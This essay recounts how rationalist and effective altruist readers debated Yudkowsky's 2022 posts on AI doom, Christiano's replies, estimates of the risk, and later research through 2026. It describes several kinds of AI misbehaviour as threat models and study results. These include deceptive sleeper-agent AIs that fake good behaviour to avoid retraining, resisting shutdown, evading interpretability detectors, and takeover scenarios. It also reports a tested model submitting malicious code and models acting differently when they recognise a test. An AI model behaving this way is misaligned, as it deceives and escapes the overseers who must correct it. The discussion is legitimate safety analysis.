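# How r/slatestarcodex and Astral Codex Ten readers argued over Yudkowsky's 2022 posts "Death With Dignity" and "AGI Ruin"

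## What the two posts said and where readers discussed them

In April and June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, published two posts on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI that he founded in 2009. In both he wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, will almost certainly kill everyone on Earth. He had worked on this danger for about two decades. In 2000 he co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

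Readers argued about the two posts on LessWrong, on the effective altruism movement's forum (the EA Forum), and in the community around Astral Codex Ten (ACX), the blog of the Californian psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Much of the dispute concerned P(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Readers also disagreed over whether to believe Yudkowsky and whether publicly predicting catastrophe does harm.

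### The April post

Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on 1 April 2022. He began by claiming that humanity will not solve alignment in time or even try very hard. MIRI had not solved it, and he gave the schemes of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, no chance of working before the AI company DeepMind destroyed the world. He thought Chris Olah's research into what happens inside neural networks might at best let somebody at DeepMind warn the management that a system could be planning to deceive its operators. In the meeting he imagined next, the managers ask what to do and nobody knows, and the project continues because the warning is uncertain and competitors are close behind. If DeepMind and its rival Anthropic both held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world perhaps a year later.

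Anyone who believes this will struggle to stay motivated, since doubling a chance that rounds to 0% still leaves one that rounds to 0%. Yudkowsky proposed aiming instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. In his view, a laboratory whose managers heard a proper warning and went ahead for defensible reasons would die with more dignity than one where nobody had tried to find out about the danger.

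Yudkowsky also defined dignity technically, as any improvement in humanity's log odds of survival. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. For a probability p, the log odds in base 2 are log₂(p ÷ (1 − p)), measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Log odds, in bits |
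|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −9.96 |
| 0.2% | 1 to 499 | −8.96 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 67% | about 2 to 1 | about +1 |

A project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore earns about one bit of dignity, and so does one that raises it from 50% to 67%, although the second gain is some 170 times larger in ordinary probability. Yudkowsky chose this scale because he pictured success as a logistic curve, an S-shape that is nearly flat when a project is very far from working and steep around even odds. In log odds the curve becomes a straight line, so equal progress earns equal dignity anywhere along it. Dignity thus measures how much someone has contributed, not how many expected lives the contribution saves. Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when the odds looked closer to 50%, because effort matters more where the curve is steep,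 and that he was now trying a little less hard.

Raising humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 50% takes ten bits, so ten projects worth one bit each would in principle be enough. Yudkowsky mentioned this possibility but told readers not to get their hopes up. He expected a handful of projects to add a few bits, followed by more bad news.

In the rest of the post, Yudkowsky answers an imagined questioner, mostly by ruling things out. He said that dignity does not mean accepting death, because that would not improve the log odds of survival. He also said that people should not act as if a clever scheme will work just because everyone is doomed otherwise. He thought people who reason this way do it again at the next unpleasant fact, and the world they are planning for becomes less probable each time. Three independent assumptions, each with a one in ten chance of being true, leave a plan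 suited to one possible world in a thousand. He ruled out public hysteria and lying to keep people calm. He also ruled out breaking one's ethics for a desperate plan, because the plan would fail anyway. He expected that if humanity survived, it would be because some people had kept an accurate picture of their situation and were well placed to benefit from a lucky surprise.

"Death With Dignity" does not advise giving up, and in practice a person seeking dignity would do the same work as a person seeking survival. A commenter on the EA Forum found that coincidence a little too convenient and preferred simply to aim at not dying. Other readers objected that the phrase "death with dignity" was demoralising.

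### Which parts were a joke

The date caused a good deal of confusion, which Yudkowsky had invited. In the sixth group of questions, the imagined reader asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then amends this to say that it is a preview of what he might need to say later if matters get that desperate. When the reader expresses relief, he replies that only the reader can decide which mental world to live in, and that the way to decide is to find out what is true. Just before this exchange, he explains that he wanted to leave people who might panic "an easy line of retreat".

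One LessWrong commenter strongly downvoted the post and suspected that its date gave Yudkowsky deniability for extreme claims with little support. The commenter also asked MIRI's leaders what, if anything, would change in their work. Someone from MIRI wrote a long reply, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's executive director, had endorsed. According to the reply, only the title and the sixth answer in the post were jokes. The title was a joke because believing that P(doom) is high is not a strategy, and in the sixth answer Yudkowsky half pretended that the rest was a joke. The reply described everything else as his honest view, although he used "0%" colloquially.

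The same commenter said that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, although a plurality of its research leadership, weighted by their say in decisions, thought humanity's chances were very low. Views among the research staff varied more. In a survey about a year earlier, five of them had put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The commenter acknowledged that five answers are weak evidence of the average at MIRI, but they show that not everyone who worked there shared Yudkowsky's estimate.

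Yudkowsky had said the same thing in earnest seven months before the April Fools' Day post, which is further evidence that the post was not a prank. In November 2021 MIRI published the transcript of an online chat from that September, in which an anonymous participant asked him how he would direct other researchers. He said he did not know, saw no way out through hard work alone, and suggested preparing for some unknown miracle by "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". The mainline is the course of events he considered most likely, and a miracle is a surprise that would prove his model wrong in a helpful direction. He blamed technical difficulty more than politics. He said that even a few well-coordinated projects could not align an AGI powerful enough to stop the next group from building an unaligned one within three months or two years. When MIRI described its change of strategy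 in 2024, it quoted his remark from the chat that the situation looked "incredibly grim" as an example of its own outlook.

### The June post

The April post gave very little argument for its conclusion. The commenter who had asked MIRI for clarity complained that readers kept hearing an extreme probability without the reasoning behind it or an explanation of what had changed. Yudkowsky supplied the reasoning on 5 June 2022 in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, forty-three numbered points that he introduced as a poorly organised set of rants.

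Yudkowsky would have settled for an AGI that carried out one world-changing engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, even if its values did not perfectly match human values. He also did not call the problem impossible in principle. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that turn out to work.

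"AGI Ruin" takes two ideas for granted. Under the orthogonality thesis, a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so an intelligent system won't necessarily be kind. Under instrumental convergence, systems with very different goals will pursue many of the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The post offers little to persuade readers who reject either idea, because Yudkowsky sent them elsewhere for an introduction.

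The first step in Yudkowsky's argument is that an AI could become powerful enough to kill everyone. DeepMind's program AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, and he saw no reason for a more general system to stop at the human level. In his example, such a system emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the results. The mixture forms a tiny factory that builds microscopic machines, which spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. He offered this as a lower bound on what a superhuman intelligence could do, so an objection to the chemistry does not by itself refute this part of his argument.

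Yudkowsky next argued that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system at a dangerous level of ability. Engineers usually learn from failure, as when a rocket explodes and they build another. But a misaligned AGI strong enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to try again. He attributed most of the lethality to this constraint, and thought that with unlimited retries humanity would work out the answer within a century. Experiments on weaker systems help only so far, because some problems may not appear early. A weak system has no real opportunity to overthrow its makers, so testing it cannot fully show what a stronger one would do with that opportunity.

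Yudkowsky thought people could only postpone building AGI, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. Two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, he expected five others to have it. Readers were still arguing over this claim four years later, in the LessWrong comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had never denied that powerful actors could hold back for a time, only that this would remove the deadline unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

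Yudkowsky argued that building only weak, safe AI would not help, because somebody else would build the strong kind. The first responsible developers would therefore have to use their AGI for a "pivotal act", a very large action that prevents everyone else from making a lethal system. His usual example was destroying every GPU, the type of chip AI runs on, though he said he did not advocate this and meant it only to show the scale of the task. He thought any system capable of a pivotal act could also kill everyone, so developers could not rely on a system too weak to be dangerous.

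The longest part of the list explains why he expected that system to be misaligned. Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to improve its score. They cannot train it on situations where a mistake would kill them, so they have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones, where the system is cleverer and has new options.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that it will not carry over is human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet people do not pursue that aim as such, and once they were clever enough they invented contraception. By analogy, training very hard on an exact target need not produce a system with that target as its goal. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this is one case, but he thought it outweighed other comparisons because no other optimising process is known to have produced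 general intelligence.

He added a reason to expect the same result again. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it may not correct a wrong goal, because a system with one may behave perfectly well in training. He concluded that abilities will extend to new situations further than alignment does. The scoring is also weak when people hand out the rewards, because a system can earn them by deceiving or replacing those people instead of doing what they want.

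Corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it or turn it off, posed a similar problem. MIRI had tried and failed to find a mathematical description of an agent that would allow its own shutdown without trying to cause it. Yudkowsky also thought a rapid takeoff was likely, meaning that AI would go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Several safeguards could then fail at about the same time, before anyone had learned from the first failure.

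Yudkowsky argued that looking inside the network would not solve the problem, even if researchers learned to do it well. Knowing that a system is planning murder would not show them how to build one that isn't. And if developers trained a system against a detector of bad thoughts, they would partly get better thoughts and partly get bad thoughts that the detector misses.

Yudkowsky closed by arguing that nobody had a plan that would survive these difficulties. He claimed he could immediately identify a major flaw in any proposed plan, and he accused most AI safety researchers of choosing problems on which they could succeed and publish. In a world that was going to survive, he wrote, people would have written a plan decades earlier and would not leave the fault-finding to "one tired guy with health problems". Readers can assess his evolution analogy for themselves, but his verdict on every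 existing plan depends heavily on his own judgement of other people's work.

Yudkowsky does not assign a probability to each step in "AGI Ruin" and multiply them together. His conclusion that doom is nearly certain requires all of the main steps to hold, but a reader could accept that AGI might overpower humanity and still doubt that training must fail, as Christiano's reply showed two weeks later.

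### The blog and its subreddit

The April post alone drew more than 500 comments on LessWrong, where many readers had followed Yudkowsky for years. Alexander's blog had a broader audience. It began in 2013 as Slate Star Codex and became ACX in 2021. It grew out of the rationalist community, a mostly online subculture whose members use probability theory and cognitive science to try to reason better. In *What is Astral Codex Ten?*, Alexander lists the blog's usual subjects, which include psychiatry, medicine, genetics, economics, politics and AI.

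A reader created r/slatestarcodex, a forum on Reddit. In *De-sneering my life*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it as the place on Reddit to discuss the blog, and Alexander as never much more than its figurehead. The subreddit's threads were not available for this account, which draws on the comment sections of ACX, Alexander's posts, and replies on LessWrong and the EA Forum. The stored comments do not include usernames, so this account refers to their writers as commenters.

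In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 219*, from April 2022, Alexander announced that he would move all his AI posts to "Machine Alignment Mondays", so that readers would know how much to expect and would not worry about AI crowding out everything else. He conceded that some of this material was less popular than his usual posts, but he thought it was important and said he was willing to spend "accrued social capital" on it, at a rate he promised to keep sustainable. He did not connect the change with Yudkowsky's post.

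## Readers who accepted the danger but not the near-certainty

Three days after Yudkowsky posted "Death With Dignity", Alexander published *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on ACX. He was summarising a debate from late 2021, so neither he nor his commenters were answering the April post. But they were arguing about the same forecast, and the comments already include several objections to Yudkowsky's confidence.

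### The lump and the bomb

One commenter could not trust an analysis with such wide error bars, when nobody even knew which quantities mattered. Someone replied that if Yudkowsky was right, helplessness would not save humanity. A third comment offered a medical analogy in which a patient sends a doctor a photo of a small lump. The doctor says the photo is not enough for a diagnosis and asks the patient to come in for tests. The lump may well be life-threatening, but telling the doctor so does not make it easier to diagnose from the photo.

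Other readers accepted the comparison but drew a different lesson from it. One wrote that a doctor who could not confirm cancer from a photo would not tell the patient to stop worrying, and asked what the equivalent of a biopsy would be. Another thought that Yudkowsky and Christiano would both happily spend millions of dollars on a real test, but that the only one available was to build AGI and see whether humanity survived. A defender of the analogy conceded that there were no obviously good tests, and thought that in that case the doctor should say the lump is likely nothing and not agonise over how the disease might progress.

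The analogy doesn't support that advice. Doctors can say "likely nothing" because they have seen many lumps and most were harmless, but nobody has a record of past AGIs to consult.

A sarcastic commenter compared the sceptics to people who would have dismissed the physicists' warning about an atomic bomb because nobody had yet made one. A critic replied that the commenter had chosen the example with hindsight, and that a fairer comparison was with somebody who saw radium glow and immediately wrote to the president about city-destroying weapons. The critic has a point, because when Albert Einstein signed his letter to Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939, physicists had already split uranium and detected the neutrons that could sustain a chain reaction. Readers in 2022 had no comparable measurement for AGI. The bomb example shows that people can be right to act before a demonstration, but not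 that this particular warning is sound.

Christiano had predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one. Another commenter expected neither ever to happen and described the debate as one between an extreme position and a hyper-extreme one, which risked making the extreme one look moderate. The AI dangers that did worry this reader were trading algorithms that crash the stock market and people who kill each other with drones.

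### Why the speed of takeoff matters

Christiano predicted a gradual takeoff, which he defined as one where world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, doubles in four years before it doubles in one. If that happens, people will see that something enormous is happening and can test systems slightly below human level before they face anything worse. If AI skips the four-year doubling, they will need a finished theory of alignment beforehand. Christiano was less sure of a gradual takeoff than his role in the debate suggests, and gave a fast one about one chance in three.

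Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was the step from chimpanzees to humans. Neuron counts rose roughly fourfold from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, yet only the second increase produced mathematics and nuclear weapons. Christiano answered that evolution had never been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused ability. AI companies, by contrast, are always trying to make useful products and should pick up such gains as they go. This convinced Alexander to stop giving the chimpanzee example much weight.

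Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about AI that improves AI. Christiano expected AI that was mediocre at this to come before AI that was great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't behave so smoothly. He gave the example of a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones but grows without limit at 1.001. Alexander sided with Christiano again, because programming assistants were already speeding up AI research a little without setting off runaway improvement.

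Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's version a 69% chance, about four points lower than before the debate. Alexander concluded that Christiano had won outright, but that Yudkowsky had moved opinion towards his own view. The two eventually settled on a bet about whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Yudkowsky thought slightly more likely than Christiano did. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, and Alexander had said in advance that such a result should move people slightly towards Yudkowsky's view.

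Alexander ended with a comment from a reader who thought the gradual takeoff Christiano expected might be more frightening than a sudden one. The reader argued that the strategic situation would keep changing before anyone could carry out a plan, and that fairly unintelligent systems might kill everyone before highly intelligent ones arrived.

### What a 1% risk is worth

In an ACX open thread later that April, a commenter wrote that it was crazy for a blogger as good as Alexander to take alignment so seriously. Another reader replied that the chance of AGI causing a global catastrophe in the next 25 years was maybe 1%. This reader thought Yudkowsky overstated the case but still believed the problem deserved billions of dollars in research, and asked how much halving that risk would be worth if the damage lay somewhere between $1 trillion and human extinction.

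Halving a 1% risk of losing $1 trillion is worth $5 billion, because it removes half a percentage point of risk. If each of eight billion lives counts for $1 million, which is far less than US regulators use, extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, and halving a 1% risk of it would be worth $40 trillion. A reader can therefore reject nearly all of Yudkowsky's pessimism and still want to spend far more on the problem than anyone was spending in 2022. The weak point is the assumption that money can halve the risk. The commenter supposed this for the sake of the question, and someone who thinks the research is useless would value the spending at zero.

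By Yudkowsky's measure, halving a 1% risk earns almost exactly one bit of dignity, though it adds only half a percentage point to the chance of survival. For a reader who puts the risk at 33%, one bit raises the chance of survival from 67% to 80%. Readers with middling estimates therefore have the most to gain from the same amount of progress.

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropic funder of AI safety work, made this argument on the EA Forum in *Success without dignity*, whose title is a reply to Yudkowsky's. He denied that humanity was stuck at the flat bottom of the logistic curve. He thought luck could be enough, and that people should assume so until someone produced a conclusive argument for doom. He also thought extra effort was most valuable because things could go many different ways.

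### Alexander's one in three

In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, published in March 2023, Alexander put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 33%. He admitted that his estimate shifted more than he could justify, and he listed it alongside other people's.

| Person or group | Estimate listed by Alexander |
|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 2% |
| Will MacAskill, philosopher | 3% |
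| Median machine-learning researcher in a survey by Katja Grace | 5–10% |
| Paul Christiano | 10–20% |
| Average person working on alignment | about 30% |
| Scott Alexander | about 33% |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 35% |
| Holden Karnofsky, on a somewhat related question | 50% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 90% |

Yudkowsky looks more isolated here than he was. Alexander said so, and explained that he couldn't think of other well-known pessimists who had published a number. Including the five MIRI researchers who had answered between 66% and 98% would make Yudkowsky look somewhat less isolated.

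Alexander granted most of the usual story, in which a superintelligence with a single inhuman goal invents a weapon that kills everyone, but he doubted that such a system would arrive before any other useful AI. He argued that an AI able to invent superweapons alone and in secret would have to be much cleverer than Einstein, and that generations of AI about as clever as Einstein, which mostly do what people ask, should come first. He imagined these in the 2030s and the AI that could kill everyone in the 2040s.

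He saw several ways the intermediate systems could save us. Millions of copies might do the equivalent of centuries of human work on alignment. Researchers might learn enough from each generation's failures to manage the next. The failures might frighten governments into slowing down. Or the friendly systems might block the weapons first, for instance by developing vaccines against a virus they recognized as easy to make more dangerous. The friendly systems would also have all the computing power and human help they wanted, while the world-killer would have to hide.

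Alexander's more pessimistic friends gave him the best reply, which he included in the post. An AI that people trained to bake cakes might actually want to make a strange crystal of sugar and fat. If it is clever, it knows that people would retrain it if it made crystals, so it bakes excellent cakes and waits. Alexander compared it to a Soviet sympathiser who acts like a patriotic American until he gets a job at the CIA. People would fix the bugs that make an AI stupid but miss the ones that make it deceptive. If the intermediate AIs are sleeper agents of this kind, they will hand over a convincing but wrong solution to alignment.

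Much therefore depends on how early AIs become coherent, meaning that they pursue one goal consistently instead of following a jumble of habits. Alexander wrote that he would expect us to die if this happened at around IQ 150, and to muddle through if it happened at around IQ 1000. It also matters whether checking a solution is easier than finding one. Schoolchildren can use Newton's calculus and see that it works, but his theory of gravity also looked correct, and it took Einstein to find the flaw.

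In the comments, one reader would not accept the opening assumptions, complaining that whenever anyone asked how the AI would persuade people or stay hidden, the answer was another analogy. Several others criticized the nanotechnology argument. They pointed out that bacteria have been evolving for a billion years to grow inside hosts that resist them, and that a nanobot would have to live on the same chemical energy. One commenter argued that a human needs a fire, a forge and some iron to kill a tiger, and that a microscopic machine can't carry a forge.

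A commenter on the other side pointed out that an AI would not need to beat every microbe. Pandemics and crop diseases might be enough to wipe out humanity, and keeping the AI's chips and power stations running afterwards would be harder. Alexander similarly thought a world-killing AI would have to wait until robots ran industry unless it could build an "industrial base in a can". If such nanotechnology is impossible, the danger remains but arrives more slowly.

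The most damaging objection to Alexander's optimistic case came from a commenter who wrote that he had assumed, without saying so, that all the clever humans would be on humanity's side. Someone answered that the first group to control a superintelligence would probably be a company or government with no wish to destroy the world, which would give others time to build defences, as with nuclear weapons. Another reader replied that a government had used nuclear weapons, and had stopped only when rivals got them too.

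### What people can learn before the critical try

Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin", posted on LessWrong in June 2022, contains the most useful statement of the disagreement. He agreed with much of Yudkowsky's list. He thought there was a good chance that AI would deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, and that people might not agree on the danger until very late. He also accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical try.

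Christiano accepted that there is only a single critical try at alignment. He rejected a second claim, which he thought Yudkowsky kept conflating with the first, that people can learn little about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. He argued that researchers can build small models of alignment failures and see what fixes them. They can also set standards for understanding a network and test whether they meet them. But they lack the pressure that normally forces engineers to solve a problem, because a company can sell a valuable AI product without having solved alignment. He concluded that the single critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions and only somewhat harder for science.

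He also thought evolution was the wrong analogy and animal breeding a closer one, because natural selection has no goal, whereas developers can watch what they are getting and change the training. He expected that if people had bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, it would have worked, at least across the range of abilities humans now have. He did not claim that such breeding would never fail.

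Yudkowsky can accept all of this about weak systems, because he never thought their good behaviour was much evidence of how stronger ones would behave. The sleeper agent is another version of the same point. The two men's underlying disagreement is about how closely the failures people survive will resemble the one they might not, and in 2022 they had few examples to argue over.

### The evidence by the end of 2026

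There are now many more. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in "Teaching Claude Why" that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training them directly on cases like those in the test raised their scores on it but did not improve their results in separate audits. Christiano expected experiments to provide practical lessons like this. But the direct training failed in the way Yudkowsky feared, since the improvement did not carry over to new situations.

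In December, Lindsey (2026) gave a less cheerful account of the wider situation at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read what the models do write may catch less.

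Some of the failures now happen outside the laboratory. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often and more often said that they were being tested. The result is hard to interpret because developers may have learned something from the failure, or the models may have got better at recognising a test. Christiano raised the same difficulty in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants.

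Alexander's hope for intermediate AIs has fared better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, and asked them to devise training to reduce each one. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to do the same, and the best automated methods beat theirs. The improvements held up in separate audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose failures that public benchmarks can measure so that a bad method could not pass by persuading a human judge. But a sleeper agent would do its damage on problems that lack such benchmarks.

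evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a LessWrong post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, combined the two attitudes. Its author considered most current language models pretty well aligned and remained very worried about future ones.

Christiano has become far more alarmed. He opened the lectures by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and a president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person facing the US military. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano hoped that governments would slow it down, but still thought the risk exceptionally high. A few days later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was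 nearer 10% than 1%, and that superintelligence had perhaps a one in three chance of arriving within that year if nobody slowed down.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 10–20% in Alexander's table, since a takeover might leave many people alive. They are still a large change for someone readers had long cited as the moderate alternative to Yudkowsky. He worries that progress is too fast, that AI companies cannot keep their systems from being stolen, and that nobody is ready to notice trouble and stop. These are still mostly the institutional problems he had singled out in 2022. He also thinks a slowdown would help a good deal, whereas Yudkowsky expected it only to postpone the end.

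Alexander moved the other way. In June 2026, in *My AI Opinions*, he gave a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for people to stop would want to eliminate humanity. He would have said 50% if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encourage. Language models had turned out friendlier than he had feared, and he still expected automated researchers to arrive in time. If humanity escaped elimination, he saw a 30% chance that something else would permanently ruin its future, such as an AI-backed dictatorship or a nuclear war along the way. Together, those figures put the chance of a permanently bad outcome at 44%, so the 20% figure alone understates how worried he is.

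Alexander and Christiano disagree a great deal about how fast AI would progress. Alexander thinks automated alignment researchers will most likely arrive in the early 2030s and vastly superhuman AI late in the decade, which would give those researchers several years to prepare. Christiano thinks the whole sequence might fit into one year. Alexander also gives only even odds that a disaster as frightening as the September 11 attacks would warn people before it was too late, because a clever enough system would wait and companies could dismiss smaller accidents as ordinary bugs.

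Alexander suspected he was optimistic partly because he didn't understand alignment techniques well enough to see their flaws. Most specialists in those techniques were more worried than he was, while most other AI experts and most ordinary people were less worried. He gave the specialists and everyone else about equal weight.

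## Readers who doubted the messenger

When Alexander gave equal weight to the specialists and to everyone else, he was deciding whose opinion to trust. His readers had been deciding whether to trust Yudkowsky since 2022, often less politely. Some questioned why he and the people around him believed in the danger, while others asked how his earlier predictions had turned out. People often hold true beliefs for bad reasons, so a suspect motive doesn't show that a belief is false. A poor record doesn't show it either, but it matters when deciding whether to defer to someone, meaning to adopt their estimate because of who they are, without checking the argument.

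### The "intellectually angry" reader

In the ACX open thread of April 2022, a fan of the blog called Alexander's interest in alignment crazy. They described themselves as "intellectually angry" and felt that somebody was wrong and they could do nothing about it. They thought the Enlightenment had followed Aristotle in relying on observation, whereas rationalists followed Plato and felt free to do without it. They considered Alexander brilliant with data, but thought that where there was none, persuasive friends changed his mind too easily. They also wanted him to host a debate with people who didn't think AGI was a major risk. That was a reasonable request, since he had just devoted a long post to Yudkowsky and Christiano, who both took the danger seriously.

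The reader who had put the risk at 1% replied that an empiricist need not assign zero probability to everything that has never happened, because history is full of unprecedented events with large consequences. Another quoted Yudkowsky's list of rationalist virtues, which includes empiricism and advises, "Do not ask which beliefs to profess, but which experiences to anticipate." Someone else thought professing empiricism was worth little, since every huckster politician claims to follow the data.

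Yudkowsky's advice to ask what experiences a belief leads us to anticipate is a good test. "AGI Ruin" does not do especially well on it, because the post gives readers few distinctive experiences to anticipate before the extinction it predicts.

Another commenter suspected that rationalists had absorbed the belief from their culture, and compared their evidence to the evidence Christians give for Christianity. Someone replied that many rationalists had heard the argument and some had found it convincing, which is not evidence for or against it.

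### Religion, ego and convenience

One reader in the same thread recognised the attitude of an end-times church, smugly waiting for everyone else to admit it was right. This reader had left graduate school in physics after noticing a fantasy behind their interest in it. The fantasy was to study something arcane for decades, then emerge with a discovery like relativity and collect a Nobel Prize. They suspected that people who warn about AI had a similar need to be on the right side of something huge.

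But the reader conceded that their own opposition was "JUST as emotional", because it started from a wariness of people who want to be important. They thought only a proper calculation could get beyond this, and advised anyone who did one and ended up worried to avoid sounding like a prophet.

Yudkowsky did not follow that advice. In "AGI Ruin" he presents himself as almost the only person finding the flaws in everyone's plans, and a reader who suspects him of self-importance will find plenty to quote. The comparison with religion fits less well, because preachers of the end times usually promise to save the faithful, while Yudkowsky told his readers that they would die with everyone else and that his own institute had failed.

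A commenter on Alexander's post of 4 April made the charge of convenience. Effective altruists, the commenter wrote, had looked for the best way to do good and settled on malaria, which meant paying other people to go door to door in Africa with pills and bed nets. Then they discovered that the world's most pressing problem was one that people solve by coding and debating, which clever, nerdy people in the Bay Area already loved. The commenter described the result as rationalists paying each other to run debate clubs, and added that the risk could still be real, but that it was "really convenient".

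The convenience is a reason to check the argument more carefully, and it matters more to someone who only counts how many people agree. People who already find the subject gripping are more likely to spend years on it, so the average estimate among those who do may be too high.

Motives can also make forecasts less alarming. In 2026, ACX readers discussed why a well-known forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at a large philanthropic funder, had put AGI as late as the 2050s. One suspected that social pressure had pulled her towards an answer that sounded reasonable. Another replied that she had relied on the only study of algorithmic progress then available, and that its figure was far too low. A third had often tried to adjust for forecasters' motives instead of looking at their statements and track records, and had found this "easy to justify mentally, but also actively misleading".

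### Yudkowsky's past predictions

Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, examined Yudkowsky's record most thoroughly. In his EA Forum post *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He wrote most of the post after "Death With Dignity", which had alarmed many readers despite containing little new argument. He estimated a low-to-mid single-digit percentage chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century. He also warned that he had cherry-picked his six examples and that a full survey would be more favorable to Yudkowsky.

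The oldest example dates from 1999, when Yudkowsky was about twenty. He guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and thought that people were virtually certain to misuse it and that extinction would follow by default. As Garfinkel understood it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. The institute originally set out to build a superintelligence itself, before anyone could build nanoweapons.

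In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently believed that his small team could do this. The institute's best guess was that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute also worked on a new programming language called Flare, and opened its documentation with a foreword titled "Earth Needs Flare".

The third example is a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team uses a few deep insights, and not much computing power, to write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and accumulated knowledge. When Hanson raised the idea of the economy growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said this sounded right only for the last stage, after the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had given weak reasons for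 such an extreme forecast, and that a decade of progress driven by huge amounts of computing power and data had supported Hanson's view. Hanson, for his part, had praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.

In two more examples, Yudkowsky was more confident than his arguments justified. He recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when the case for it still relied on a sudden takeoff that many researchers have since come to doubt. In 2016 he emphasised "coherence arguments", which start from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose choices satisfy certain rules of consistency acts as if maximising the expected value of some quantity. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that the theorem alone predicts very little, including whether a very capable AI will relentlessly pursue a goal, because almost any behaviour maximises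 something if the quantity can be chosen freely.

The last example is that Yudkowsky had never, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken this record into account.

### What a mixed record is worth

In a long reply on the EA Forum, one commenter said that using the first example was about as sensible as digging up somebody's old school essays. Yudkowsky already asks visitors to his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as "written by a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". The commenter pointed out that the 2001 forecast was presented as only a guess. They also thought the three later positions were broadly correct and that Yudkowsky still held them, so nobody could fairly accuse him of hiding a change of mind.

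Someone answered that disowning a prediction does not remove it from the record. The commenter replied that people who visibly learn from a mistake are less likely to repeat it. Garfinkel said he had looked for an explanation from Yudkowsky of what the nanotechnology episode had taught him about forecasting AI, and had not found one. The commenter pointed to a dialogue in which Yudkowsky brings up his 1999 forecast of "nanowar, before 2015". Yudkowsky says there that almost nobody at the time attached probabilities to such forecasts, and that he can see why someone might think the episode relevant. He also calls arguments from a person's reckless youth invalid and distasteful.

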